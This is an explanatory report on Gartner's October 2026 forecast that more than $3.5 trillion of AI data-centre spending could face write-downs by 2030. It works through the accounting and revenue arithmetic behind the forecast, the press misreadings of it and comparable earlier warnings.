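# Gartner's forecast that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could face write-downs by 2030

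## What Gartner said in October 2026

Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, announced on 14 October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be "exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030 if AI providers keep up their current pace of capital spending (Gartner, 2026). AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, servers and networks that companies use to train and run AI models. In accounting, an asset is impaired when its owner can no longer expect to earn back its value in the accounts. Gartner uses "AI provider" to mean any company that supplies AI products or computing power, including Microsoft and start-ups that own no data centres.

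Hong (2026), citing Gartner's analysis in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reported that AI capital spending would total $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. Annual spending would approach $2 trillion in 2030, well over 1% of world output.

Will Sommer, a senior director analyst, presented the forecast. Sommer wrote the research with Mark McDonald and John Lovelock, according to *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026). Sommer works on economic forecasting and previously led teams at the US Energy Information Administration that modelled long-term energy trends, according to Gartner's staff profile. Lovelock also produces Gartner's regular forecasts of total AI spending.

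The press release summarises a paid research note, "Prepare for AI Market Consolidation: Capital Write-Downs Could Exceed $4 Trillion by 2032". *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (Hart, 2026) dates the note to the same day. Gartner addressed it to product leaders, the people at technology companies who decide what a product does and which AI models and cloud services it uses. In the passage that Hong quotes, Gartner tells them not to treat write-downs as "an infrastructure problem alone", because their suppliers may merge, change prices or discontinue models. It advises them to plan for far fewer AI suppliers by the end of the decade. The write-down forecast is a premise of that advice. Investors have given the forecast the most attention, but they were not its main audience.

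Gartner made a similar argument in October 2025, when it said that the supply of agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) far exceeded demand (Gartner, 2025). It expected a correction in which undifferentiated AI companies and their investors would lose out, while established companies with plenty of capital acquired the promising technology and staff. The 2026 note extends the argument from AI software to the data centres that run it.

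Gartner's revenue in 2025 was $6.5 billion, according to Daily Research News Online's *Gartner Momentum Slows* (2026). Most of that comes from selling research. In the second quarter of 2026, its research business, Insights, earned $1.29 billion of its $1.68 billion in revenue, and conferences and consulting earned the rest. Gartner says it has close to 14,000 client organisations in about 90 countries. Technology vendors make up a little under a quarter of its contract value, according to its 2024 annual report, so some of the companies whose spending it doubts may well be customers. Gartner does not audit accounts or rate debt, and its forecast does not require any company to write down its servers. Its press release also advertises the paid note, which is a reason for caution about the very large headline figure.

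### The headline figures

The South African trade site IT-Online reprinted nearly all of the release in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). The release's argument depends on six figures.

| Amount | Period | What Gartner is counting |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 trillion | 2026 | AI providers' spending on AI infrastructure |
| $6 trillion | 2027–2030 | AI providers' further spending on AI infrastructure |
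| $8.5 trillion | Through 2030 | Revenue that owners of AI data centres would need to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return |
| At most $3.6 trillion | Through 2030 | Business and consumer AI revenue attributable to AI data centres |
| Over $3.5 trillion | By the end of 2030 | Infrastructure spending exposed to impairment, if the current pace continues |
| Over $4 trillion | Through 2032 | Asset value exposed to write-down risk, on the same path |

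The table includes figures for spending, revenue and asset value, which press coverage has tended to confuse. The $4.9 trillion behind Hong's headline is a revenue gap, calculated by subtracting $3.6 trillion from a target of $8.5 trillion that already includes a healthy profit. The $3.5 trillion is the amount of infrastructure whose value might be in doubt, and simple arithmetic can't derive it from the revenue gap or the gap from it.

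Gartner also distinguishes between two kinds of data centre owner. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies with other big businesses, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and Gartner thinks their varied income could plausibly sustain AI investment for years. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialise in renting out computing power built for AI. They have much less other income to rely on, and Gartner predicts that over 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030.

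### From a $100 server to a write-down

To see how the accounting works, suppose a company buys a server for $100. The purchase is capital spending, or capex, which means money spent on a long-lived asset. The company spreads the cost over the server's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the machine, rather than charging the whole $100 against its profit in the year it pays. If the useful life is five years, the company charges $20 a year, which is called depreciation. The server's book value is the cost not yet charged, which is $80 after one year, $60 after two, and nothing after five.

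If the company rents the server to customers for $50 a year and pays $15 a year for electricity, staff and upkeep, its operating profit after the $20 of depreciation is $15, or $12 after tax at 20%. Its return on invested capital (ROIC) is therefore 12%, because it earns $12 on the $100 it invested. Gartner assumes the same 12% as the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which investors judge an investment worth making.

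If the rent is only $45, the profit after tax drops to $8 and the return to 8%, which is below the hurdle. The investment still makes money, so the company has nothing to write down. At a rent of $35, the server would only earn back its cost, since $35 less $15 of running costs leaves $20 a year, or $100 over five years.

Suppose a better chip comes out after two years and pushes the rent down to $30. After running costs, the owner can expect $15 a year for the remaining three years, or $45 in total, from a machine with a book value of $60. The asset is now impaired, so the company takes a write-down, which means it cuts the book value from $60 to $45 and reports the $15 difference as a loss. (Actual accounting rules are more involved and differ between countries.) No cash leaves the company that day, because it paid the $100 at the start.

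In this example, revenue could fall 30% short of the $50 needed for a 12% return, to $35, without causing a write-down. Gartner projects a much larger shortfall, about 58% of the revenue needed, which is why it warns of write-downs as well as disappointing returns. The comparison is loose because running costs vary and many of the servers in Gartner's total will be new in 2030, with most of their earning years still ahead.

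### What "could be exposed" means

Gartner's forecast applies only if AI providers keep spending at the "current pace", which here means increasing their annual spending. Spending $6 trillion over the four years from 2027 to 2030 averages $1.5 trillion a year, 50% more than in 2026, whereas flat spending of $1 trillion a year would total only $4 trillion. Elsewhere in the release, Gartner refers to "announced" and "planned" spending. If companies cut those plans in 2028, for example, a good part of the exposed infrastructure would never be built, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong because its condition would not have been met.

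Exposure is also different from loss. In the server example, the whole $60 of book value was exposed when the better chip arrived, and the company lost $15 of it. Lenders use the word the same way. A bank's exposure to a borrower is the full amount of the loan, even if the borrower later repays most of it. In its release, Gartner estimates the exposure but not the eventual loss. Its firmest claim is that failure to earn a sustainable return on fast-depreciating assets "would almost certainly necessitate write-downs".

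Some of the coverage makes a stronger claim than the release does. Hong, for example, explains "exposed to impairment" as "meaning it would have to be written down". Gartner is partly responsible, because it put "Capital Write-Downs Could Exceed $4 Trillion" in the title of the paid note.

A rough calculation suggests that the weaker reading is the sensible one. Suppose spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and rises by $200 billion every year, which yields the $6 trillion that Gartner expects for 2027–2030. Suppose also that companies buy evenly through each year and that all purchases have a useful life of five years. By the end of 2030, depreciation would have reduced the $7 trillion of purchases to a book value of about $3.9 trillion. Losses of $3.5 trillion at that date would mean writing off almost all of that value, including machines that still work. The yearly split is only an illustration,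 and the real book value would be higher because buildings and power equipment last far longer than servers. Even so, $3.5 trillion looks much more like a measure of how much infrastructure would be in question than a forecast of total losses.

Gartner describes the 2030 figure as "spending" and the 2032 figure as "asset value", so it is also unclear whether the 2030 figure means original cost or book value. If it means original cost, half of the $7 trillion is exposed to write-downs, and the amount still on the books would be smaller than $3.5 trillion. If it means book value, the exposed share is well over half.

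### The $1 trillion and the $2.5 trillion

Gartner also publishes a larger set of AI spending figures that is easily confused with this one. In January Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on AI would total $2.52 trillion in 2026. In May Gartner (2026) raised this to $2.59 trillion, and Kitson (2026) reported in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* that the figure had reached $2.7 trillion by September. These totals cover AI spending by all buyers. The May total includes $586 billion for services such as consulting, $453 billion for software, and smaller amounts for security, models and development tools, none of which is data centre construction. Comparing these totals with data centre owners' revenue would therefore make the shortfall look far worse than Gartner thinks it is.

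Infrastructure is the biggest item in the total, at $1.43 trillion in the May forecast. This is over $400 billion more than the "nearly $1 trillion" in the October release because the category is wider. It includes devices, AI chips and AI-optimised infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is computing power for AI that customers rent. When a bank rents such computing, the payment counts as AI spending by the bank and revenue for the cloud company, but not as capital spending by either. Rentals explain only a little of the difference, because in October 2025 Gartner (2025) expected them to reach $37.5 billion in 2026. Most of the difference presumably comes from devices, and from equipment bought by organisations that are not AI providers.

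Gartner has raised its forecast for infrastructure spending in this wide sense. In January it expected $1.75 trillion in 2027. On 13 November, a month after the impairment warning, it forecast $2.4 trillion for that year, 37% more. EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* puts the same category at $1.563 trillion for 2026. Lovelock attributed the growth to faster-than-expected demand for running AI models and to the increasing amount of computing needed for training.

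Gartner expects spending on AI-optimised servers to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027, and it attributes some of the increase to "memflation", the rising cost of the memory inside them. The higher price doesn't make a server do any more work for customers, but its owner still has to earn it back.

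## Why Gartner expects revenue to fall short

Gartner expects customers to pay a great deal for AI. Its worry is that too little of the money will reach the companies that own the data centres, and that it will come too late for the chips inside them. The public summary of its argument has five steps:

1. AI providers will spend about $7 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.
2. To cover that spending and its financing costs, and to earn a 12% return, data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030.
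3. Business and consumer AI revenue attributable to the data centres will be no more than $3.6 trillion over that period.
4. The assets lose value quickly, so owners can't simply wait for revenue to catch up.
5. Owners will therefore almost certainly have to write some of the assets down.

Even if attributable revenue were double Gartner's ceiling, it would still be $1.3 trillion below the target, so the argument doesn't depend on a precise revenue estimate.

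### The spending

The spending figures are consistent. Hong reports $7.5 trillion for 2025–2030, and subtracting the $7 trillion for 2026–2030 leaves about $0.5 trillion for 2025. In the earlier illustration, spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and rises by $200 billion a year to $1.8 trillion in 2030, not far below the $2 trillion that Gartner expects annual spending to approach.

The total may even be too low. In November, Gartner forecast $957 billion of spending on AI-optimised servers alone in 2027. On the path of steady increases, AI providers would spend $1.2 trillion that year on everything, including buildings, networks and power equipment. The two figures are compatible because other organisations will buy some of those servers, but $1.2 trillion would still leave little for anything besides servers.

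Companies seem to keep ordering AI infrastructure when prices rise. *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Lovelock described demand as "inelastic" to the rising cost of memory. This supports the first step of the argument but makes the second harder to satisfy, because owners have to earn back the higher price.

Sommer told Bloomberg, as Dina reports, "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be." A full-stack company supplies everything from the computing power to the finished AI product. Each company's plan might make sense if it won a large share of the market, but the plans can't all succeed, so the companies together would build more than the market can pay for.

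### What a 12% return demands

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that will last six years and then be worth nothing. To recover its money and earn 12% a year on the part it has not yet recovered, the company needs about $24.3 billion a year after paying running costs. If the equipment lasts only four years, it needs about $32.9 billion a year, or 35% more.

The calculation works like the repayments on a loan. Part of each year's $32.9 billion pays the 12% return, and the rest pays back capital, so the return due shrinks as the balance does. For the equipment that lasts four years, in billions of dollars:

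| Year | Capital to recover at start of year | 12% return | Capital paid back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 12.0 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 9.5 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 6.7 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 3.5 | 29.4 |

In general, equipment that costs C and lasts n years must yield C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) a year, where r is the required return. (This ignores tax and assumes that the money arrives at the end of each year.)

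Most of the yearly amount goes to repaying the capital. Even if investors wanted no return, the six-year equipment would have to yield $16.7 billion a year. Cutting the required return from 12% to 8% would lower the yearly amount from $24.3 billion to $21.6 billion, while cutting the equipment's life from six years to five would raise it to $27.7 billion. The lifespan of the chips is disputed, and arguing that they will last longer than Gartner assumes is therefore a bigger objection to its forecast than arguing that 12% is too high.

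Customers have to pay more than these amounts, because the owner also has running costs. If those take 30% of revenue, the six-year equipment must bring in $34.7 billion a year and the four-year equipment $47 billion.

Companies can also calculate the return by dividing each year's profit by the full original purchase price, without subtracting the capital they have already recovered. Under this tougher test, the six-year equipment would need $16.7 billion for depreciation and $12 billion of profit, or $28.7 billion a year before tax. Gartner doesn't specify in its public material which method it used.

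### What the $8.5 trillion might contain

In the release that Gibson reprinted, Sommer says owners need $8.5 trillion "to cover announced capital spending, financing costs, and a 12% return". Taken literally, this means that revenue through 2030 must pay back the whole $7 trillion, including the cost of servers that arrive in December 2030. That would leave only $1.5 trillion for everything else. If spending rises steadily and all purchases have five-year lives, a 12% return on the book value would use up about $1.3 trillion of that. The remaining $0.2 trillion could hardly pay for five years of electricity, staff and interest.

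Alternatively, Gartner may count only the depreciation that owners would charge by the end of 2030, about $3.1 trillion on the same path. Adding the $1.3 trillion return gives $4.4 trillion. Running costs, interest and tax would have to make up the other $4.1 trillion, a little under half of all revenue, which is high but not absurd.

Even a healthy industry would, while growing quickly, miss a target that included the full cost of brand-new machines, so a target that includes only the depreciation to date is much fairer.

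Gartner may also have counted interest twice. Analysts calculate return on invested capital from profit before interest, so a 12% return already includes the interest paid to lenders. If Gartner added interest on top, the $8.5 trillion is somewhat too high. But Gartner may have used "financing costs" to mean something narrower, such as the interest companies pay while a data centre is under construction.

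### The revenue

Gartner's reason for the low revenue figure is that most companies built around AI are "asset-light", meaning that they own little infrastructure themselves. It predicts that providers with significant infrastructure will earn less than half of AI revenue. (AI developers also pass some of their revenue on to data centre owners as rent, which complicates the attribution.)

Hong also reports that Gartner expects total revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030", and companies to book no more than 30% of it against the underlying capital investments. The 30% ceiling is lower than "less than half", presumably because even a company with its own data centres spends part of its AI revenue on programmers and sales staff.

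Thirty per cent of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, far below the $3.6 trillion that Gartner attributes to data centres in the release. The $4.4 trillion is probably revenue for 2030 alone, while the $3.6 trillion is a total for several years. Gartner has not confirmed this publicly, but its other forecasts support it.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元*, printed the full table from Gartner's November forecast. Excluding infrastructure, AI spending comes to about $1.18 trillion in 2026 and $1.65 trillion in 2027. Gartner's May forecast put the 2025 figure at $0.79 trillion, so the three years add up to $3.6 trillion. If $4.4 trillion were a running total, $0.8 trillion would remain for 2028 through 2030, less than half of what Gartner expects in 2027.

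If $4.4 trillion is a yearly figure, it fits Gartner's other figures very well. To reach it, spending outside infrastructure would have to grow by 39% a year from 2027 to 2030, close to the 40% that Gartner forecasts for 2027. At that pace, the total for 2026–2030 would be about $12.7 trillion, and 30% of that is $3.8 trillion, just above Gartner's ceiling of $3.6 trillion. The categories don't match perfectly, because the October research may define consumer products more broadly than the spending forecast does, but such close agreement would be a strange coincidence if $4.4 trillion were cumulative.

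Gartner's *The New AI Challenge Isn’t Adoption. It’s AI Spend* (2026), published in August, gives a forecast that doesn't fit the others. It put all AI spending, including infrastructure, at $5.6 trillion by 2030. This must also be a yearly figure, since Gartner's May forecasts for 2026 and 2027 alone total $6.1 trillion. Subtracting $4.4 trillion leaves only $1.2 trillion for infrastructure in 2030, less than Gartner now expects for 2026. The August figure is probably out of date, because reaching it from the $4.05 trillion Gartner now forecasts for 2027 would require growth in total spending to slow from 47.5% to about 11% a year.

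If the yearly reading is right, the forecast depends heavily on the share of revenue that Gartner assigns to data centres. To collect $8.5 trillion, data centre owners would need two-thirds of the $12.7 trillion that customers spend on AI software, services and consumer products. Gartner assumes they will get a little over a quarter. A share of one half would raise their revenue to about $6.4 trillion and cut the shortfall from $4.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

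Two-thirds looks out of reach because much of the money pays for human work. Gibson reports that Gartner expects AI services, such as consulting and integration, to be a $1.2 trillion opportunity by 2030. That would be more than a quarter of the $4.4 trillion, and very little of what consultants charge goes toward computing.

### Whether customers might pay more

Gartner's research on corporate customers partly supports its caution about revenue. Lovelock said in May that organisations had "limited appetite" for using AI to change their business radically and preferred small improvements in efficiency. By September, according to Gibson, Gartner saw many of them relying on simple AI features in software they already owned. Gartner reported in August that 84% of chief financial officers struggled to measure the return on AI.

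According to the same August article, nearly all corporate use of AI runs on the most expensive models, even where cheaper ones would do as well. Gartner advises companies to match the model to the task. If they did, AI providers would earn less, unless the lower prices led customers to use much more AI.

Even so, Gartner forecasts strong demand. It expects revenue to grow by about 40% a year for several years, which is very fast for a market already worth more than $1 trillion. Lovelock also said that companies had "yet to really flex their spending potential" and that 2026 would be the turning point. Gibson reports that in September Gartner raised its forecast of growth in spending on generative AI models in 2026 from 110% to 117%. Revenue could still fall short without customers losing interest, if infrastructure spending runs far enough ahead of demand.

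The forecast looks much worse for companies that only rent out computing power. In August Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $42 billion on AI-optimised IaaS in 2026, up 96% from 2025, and $66 billion in 2027. The October release adds a forecast of $174 billion for 2030. If spending grows at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it would total about $460 billion over those four years, less than 8% of the $6 trillion that AI providers plan to spend in the same period.

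That comparison would be unfair to a company like Alphabet, which can also use its data centres to run its own products, but it points to a serious problem for a neocloud, whose main business is renting out computing. Sommer says that spending on AI-optimised IaaS will grow too slowly for most compute providers to recover their investments before newer chips replace the current generation.

### From missing revenue to write-downs

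Gartner offers the least public support for the step from low revenue to write-downs. As the server example showed, an asset can miss a 12% return without needing a write-down. Gartner allows for this by tying write-downs to the failure to earn a "sustainable" return, not to a return below 12%. But it doesn't publish the return at which it thinks write-downs begin, and the accounting rules add further conditions.

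The $4.9 trillion revenue gap can't establish the size of the write-downs, because missing revenue doesn't reduce asset value dollar for dollar. Some of the missing revenue is profit that investors hoped to earn, not money they put in, and some would have paid for electricity and staff. The gap also covers revenue only up to 2030, while an asset's value depends on all its future earnings, including those after 2030.

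Gartner's public material does not show how its revenue forecast leads to the $3.5 trillion figure, or whether it calculated the two separately. Subtracting $3.6 trillion of revenue from $7 trillion of spending gives $3.4 trillion, which is too low for a figure that Gartner describes as "more than" $3.5 trillion. This method would also be crude, since it treats every dollar of revenue as available to pay back capital. Starting from the $7.5 trillion of spending for 2025–2030 gives $3.9 trillion, which Gartner would more naturally have called "nearly $4 trillion". Gartner may instead have estimated a return for each type of owner and added up the assets of those that fell short.

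### The 2030 cut-off

An obvious objection is that much of the equipment will be nearly new in 2030. If spending rises steadily, AI providers would buy almost half of the $7 trillion of infrastructure in 2029 and 2030. If everything lasts five years, the equipment would have done only 44% of its lifetime's work by the end of 2030. Even if the business was sound and every machine was on course to earn exactly 12%, the owners would by then have collected only about $4.3 trillion after running costs, $2.7 trillion less than they had spent.

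If running costs take 30% of revenue, the owners in this example would need about $6.1 trillion from customers by the end of 2030 to be on course for 12%. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion. That would leave a shortfall of about $2.5 trillion, so the objection would explain only about half of Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap.

Looking at 2030 alone avoids most of the cut-off problem, since it compares one year's revenue with one year's needs. The equipment in service that year would have cost its owners $6.1 trillion, on average. To be on course for a 12% return, it would have to yield about $1.7 trillion after running costs. Attributable revenue would be $1.3 trillion (30% of $4.4 trillion) before running costs, so the industry would fall short even in its best year to that point.

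If investment stays on its current trajectory, Gartner expects exposure to keep growing through 2032 and doesn't expect the 12% return until the end of that year at the earliest.

The date is at least plausible. If spending keeps rising by $200 billion a year and attributable revenue keeps growing by 39% a year, revenue would reach the yearly amount needed for a 12% return by 2032, assuming the owners had no running costs. If running costs took 30% of revenue, that would happen in 2034. Both dates assume that very fast growth continues into the 2030s.

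### A loss or a delay

Gartner's figures contain some evidence that the return on this spending will arrive late rather than never. Gartner expects the amount at risk to rise by roughly $0.5 trillion between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032, from over $3.5 trillion to over $4 trillion. If AI providers kept spending about $2 trillion a year, they would add some $4 trillion of new infrastructure over those two years. The amount at risk would therefore grow by much less than the amount spent, either because revenue was catching up or because depreciation had already removed the older machines from the books.

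For an individual chip, however, a delay can cause a loss. The $100 billion of equipment with a six-year life needs to yield $24.3 billion a year to earn a 12% return. If demand is slow and the equipment yields only half of that in each of the first two years, the money covers the 12% return and almost nothing else, so the owner still has $99.7 billion to recover in four years. The equipment must then yield $32.8 billion a year, about what it would have needed if it had been built to last four years. The owner still earns its 12% if demand picks up enough in year three to provide that. If demand rises only to the level in the original plan, the owner gets back about $122 billion over the six years on the $100 billion it paid, but never earns its 12%.

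Buildings and power connections have much longer than chips to earn back their cost. A data centre that stands half empty in 2028 may be full of newer chips in 2033 and earn money for many years after that. But a chip bought in early 2027 with a five-year life will be retired before the end of 2032, and the revenue that lifts the industry's return to 12% will go to the owners of later machines. These may be the same companies, which is why a hyperscaler can reasonably accept poor returns in the early years in exchange for a strong market position. A neocloud with debts to repay may not survive long enough to benefit.

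It is also unclear what reaching 12% in 2032 would mean. Return on invested capital usually describes a single year, so a 12% return in 2032 would not make up for the poor years before it. If Gartner means that the industry will by then have earned an average of 12% a year since the spending began, investors as a group would have received the full return they asked for, but later than they had hoped. Write-downs would then depend on how unevenly that return was spread among the owners.

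### What Gartner has not published

The paid note may contain some of the missing assumptions, but the public material leaves out several that could change the result by trillions of dollars:

- Running costs. If they take half of revenue instead of 30%, $100 billion of equipment with a six-year life must bring in $48.6 billion a year instead of $34.7 billion.
- Useful lives, and how the spending divides between chips and buildings. At a 12% return, $100 billion of buildings that last 20 years must yield only $13.4 billion a year, a little over half of what six-year equipment needs.
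- The value that remains after 2030, which includes both the later earnings of new machines and whatever price the owners could get for old ones.
- The spending and revenue for each year. Revenue that arrives early helps to pay for equipment while it is still competitive, and the same total arriving in 2030 may not.
- The method for attributing revenue to data centres, including how it treats computing that a company uses to improve its own search engine or advertising.

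Gartner also presents a single path, with no range around its figures and no probability that the path will come about.

Varying only the running costs and useful life suggests how wide such a range might be. On the path of steady increases, equipment that lasts six years and has running costs of 30% would need about $5.4 trillion of revenue through 2030 to stay on course for a 12% return. Equipment that lasts four years and has running costs of 50% would need about $9.9 trillion. Gartner's $8.5 trillion is towards the upper end, and even the lower figure is $1.8 trillion more than the $3.6 trillion of revenue Gartner expects. With running costs of 30% and level earnings over each asset's life, the infrastructure would have to last about 12 years on average for $3.6 trillion to be enough. The required life would be shorter if revenue kept growing after 2030 and the older machines could still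 earn a share of it.

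## How the forecast was received, and who else sees a shortfall

Many journalists covered the forecast, but they hardly discussed these missing assumptions. Most shortened or translated Gartner's release, and a few changed its meaning.

### The coverage

India's New Indian Express ran the story on the day of the announcement. *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) explained what a write-down is and otherwise followed Gartner's text closely. Bloomberg spoke to Sommer and published its story on 15 October. On the same day, the Chinese news agency Cailian Press published a two-paragraph item, which the finance portal Eastmoney republished as *AI投资热潮暗藏风险 Gartner警告逾3.5万亿美元投资恐面临减值* (东方财富网, 2026).

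The Chinese item includes a remark by Sommer that isn't in the release. Sommer said many neoclouds are trying to build up software and services, which have higher margins and would make them more like traditional cloud companies, but perhaps only a few will manage it. This may explain the line Dina took from Bloomberg, in which Sommer said that "all of them" want to be full-stack and can't all be. If both remarks come from the same conversation, "them" probably meant the neoclouds, not the whole AI industry.

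Reports kept appearing for two weeks. International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026) restated the release on 19 October. The Thai outlet posttoday did the same on 28 October, as did Louda's *Investoři do AI mohou do čtyř let prodělat biliony dolarů, varuje Gartner* in the Czech magazine Computertrends.

A few journalists added to what was in Gartner's release. Hong, writing in Fortune on 21 October, added the most by using figures from Gartner's analysis that the release leaves out. Hong also cited a study by the trade association BOMA that put data centres at nearly 46% of private office construction in the United States in 2025, up from less than 5% a decade earlier. Hart collected spending and revenue forecasts from other firms. EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026) added figures from CoreWeave's accounts.

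Nobody seems to have recalculated the $8.5 trillion target in print, or asked how Gartner got from a revenue gap to $3.5 trillion of exposed assets. Nearly all the articles about the forecast rest on the same few hundred words from Gartner, so the number of articles is no evidence that the forecast is sound.

### Losses, closures and other misreadings

According to Louda's headline, investors in AI could lose trillions of dollars within four years, but Gartner estimated how much spending was exposed and gave no figure for losses. Readers may also take "investors" to mean shareholders, whose losses can differ from the write-downs of the companies that own the data centres. An 8% return would cause no write-down but would disappoint shareholders who wanted 12%, and a write-down they expected might barely move the share price. The article itself follows the release, except that it adds "significant"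 to Gartner's warning about write-downs.

Two other outlets also wrote of losses. The posttoday headline put "loss" next to "impairment", but the article then described the risk correctly. International Business Times wrote that trillions could be "exposed to potential losses", which is defensible if the reader notices "potential".

Reports of the neocloud prediction were less accurate. In the release that Gibson reprinted, Gartner predicts that over 80% of neoclouds will have to "cease independent operations". Hart left out "independent" and wrote that they would "cease operations". Scott (2026), in *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030*, wrote that they would "cease to exist". The Russian site ServerNews, working from a story in The Register, wrote in its headline that the neoclouds might evaporate, but in the text of *Gartner* (2026) it wrote that most would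 either leave the market or sell out to competitors. Dhruvaraj wrote in a subheading that the neoclouds would "exit independently", which is nearly the opposite of what Gartner meant.

The dropped word matters because a neocloud that Microsoft bought next year would count towards Gartner's 80% even if all its servers kept running and all its lenders were paid. posttoday has the best paraphrase, saying that the companies may close, withdraw from the market or merge. EconoTimes was also careful to point out that Gartner isn't predicting that all of these firms will shut, and that the $4.9 trillion gap is the difference between two forecasts, not a reported loss.

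Hart made a different mistake with the revenue figures, comparing single-year forecasts with a cumulative total. The article cites a forecast by MarketsandMarkets, a market research firm, that the whole AI market will be worth more than $1.8 trillion by 2030, and one by ABI Research that AI software will be worth $467 billion. It notes that both are well below the $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue that data centre owners need. But a market that reached $1.8 trillion in 2030 after growing by 40% a year would have taken in about $5.1 trillion over the five years from 2026. That is still less than $8.5 trillion, so Hart's conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin than the article implies.

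### Few replies, and a fall in share prices

Almost nobody has responded to Gartner by name. Most of the reports quote only Sommer or the release, with no dissent from rival analysts, outside economists or cloud companies. AI companies talk a lot about demand for computing, but not explicitly in reply to this forecast. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, was already arguing in 2025 that technology companies overstate how long their chips last.

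The closest thing to a response from a named person is a post by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX buys large amounts of AI infrastructure. Musk wrote on 24 October that he expected "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers", EconoTimes reports. EconoTimes mentioned both the post and Gartner's forecast in its headline, but noted that Musk hadn't mentioned Gartner or the neoclouds, or given any details of projects or capacity.

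Musk also seems to have a different worry, that chips will arrive before the buildings are ready to run them, whereas Gartner expects finished data centres to earn too little from customers. If Musk is right, some chips will get closer to obsolescence without earning anything, which would be another reason to expect write-downs. It wouldn't support the claim that customers will pay too little, and a shortage of working data centres might even push up rents for finished ones.

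Investors reacted faster than analysts did. 观点新媒体 reported on 15 October that CoreWeave's shares had fallen 15.46% after the warning (*Gartner警告3.5万亿美元AI基建或减值 CoreWeave急跌15.46%*, 2026). Scott reported double-digit falls for CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Hut 8, and said the selling had spread to Applied Digital, which builds and leases out data centres.

Gartner's forecast probably wasn't the only cause of that. Six days before the announcement, shares in CoreWeave had fallen 7% in a day, Nebius 6% and the software and cloud company Oracle 5%, according to Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*. Shares in cloud software companies hardly moved that day, and Moadel attributed the difference to how the falling companies had paid for their AI infrastructure. So investors were already nervous about data centres built with borrowed money. CoreWeave's filing for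 the end of June helps explain why. It listed $35.1 billion of debt and $16.3 billion of lease obligations, against quarterly revenue of $2.6 billion and a quarterly loss of $626 million.

The falls suggest that investors took the neocloud prediction seriously. They are weak evidence that the prediction is right, since the sellers were mostly reacting to the same press release as everyone else. They also provide very little evidence about the $3.5 trillion of assets, which belong largely to much bigger companies.

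Scott also contrasted the October warning with a more optimistic Gartner forecast from June. According to *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026), Gartner expected neoclouds to capture 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. Both forecasts could be right, because a fast-growing market can still have far too many companies. The neoclouds' share would be about $53 billion a year. CoreWeave's latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to about $10 billion a year, so five companies of its present size could earn all of that while dozens of smaller ones were sold or closed.

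### Earlier warnings, from $600 billion to $6 trillion

*AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, is the best-known early version of Gartner's calculation. Cahn started with the annual rate of AI chip sales that Nvidia, the main maker, was expected to reach by the end of that year, about $150 billion. He doubled it because chips account for only about half the cost of building and running a data centre. He then doubled it again because the companies that use the chips need a gross margin of about 50%, meaning that half their revenue is left after paying for computing. This gave $600 billion in required annual revenue. Cahn made what he considered generous guesses about the big technology companies' AI revenue and still found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

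In November 2025, JPMorgan analysts instead estimated the revenue needed to give investors a 10% return on the AI spending that the bank expected through 2030. They arrived at about $650 billion a year, in perpetuity, which they compared to an extra $35 a month from every iPhone user.

Two months earlier, the consulting firm Bain & Company had estimated that meeting the demand for AI computing would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030. Cloud companies can sustain roughly one dollar of capital spending for every four dollars of revenue, so Bain concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year. It expected revenue to fall $800 billion short of that.

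Hart reports that a year later, in September 2026, Bain put the revenue needed at more than $6 trillion a year by 2031, triple its earlier target. Bain expected existing consumer and business services to supply $1.8 trillion of that. Companies would have to develop new kinds of product, such as autonomous machines and advanced drug discovery, to supply the remaining $4.2 trillion. Hart doesn't describe how Bain reached the new figure. If Bain kept its four-to-one ratio of revenue to capital spending, $6 trillion of revenue corresponds to $1.5 trillion of capital spending a year, the same amount Gartner expects AI providers to average from 2027 to 2030.

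These targets have risen mainly because the spending has. By Gartner's figures, AI infrastructure spending roughly doubles between 2025 and 2026, while customers' spending on everything else in AI, from software to consulting, rises by about half.

Forecasters also keep raising their figures for later years. Software Strategies Blog, which tracks technology forecasts, reports that Gartner raised its estimate of spending on data centre systems in 2030 by 58% in a single quarterly update, from $1.36 trillion to $2.16 trillion. In October 2025, IDC, another research firm, forecast $758 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2029. By July 2026 it had raised that forecast to $1.08 trillion. Between January and August, Dell'Oro Group, which specialises in data centre and network equipment, nearly doubled its forecast for 2030.

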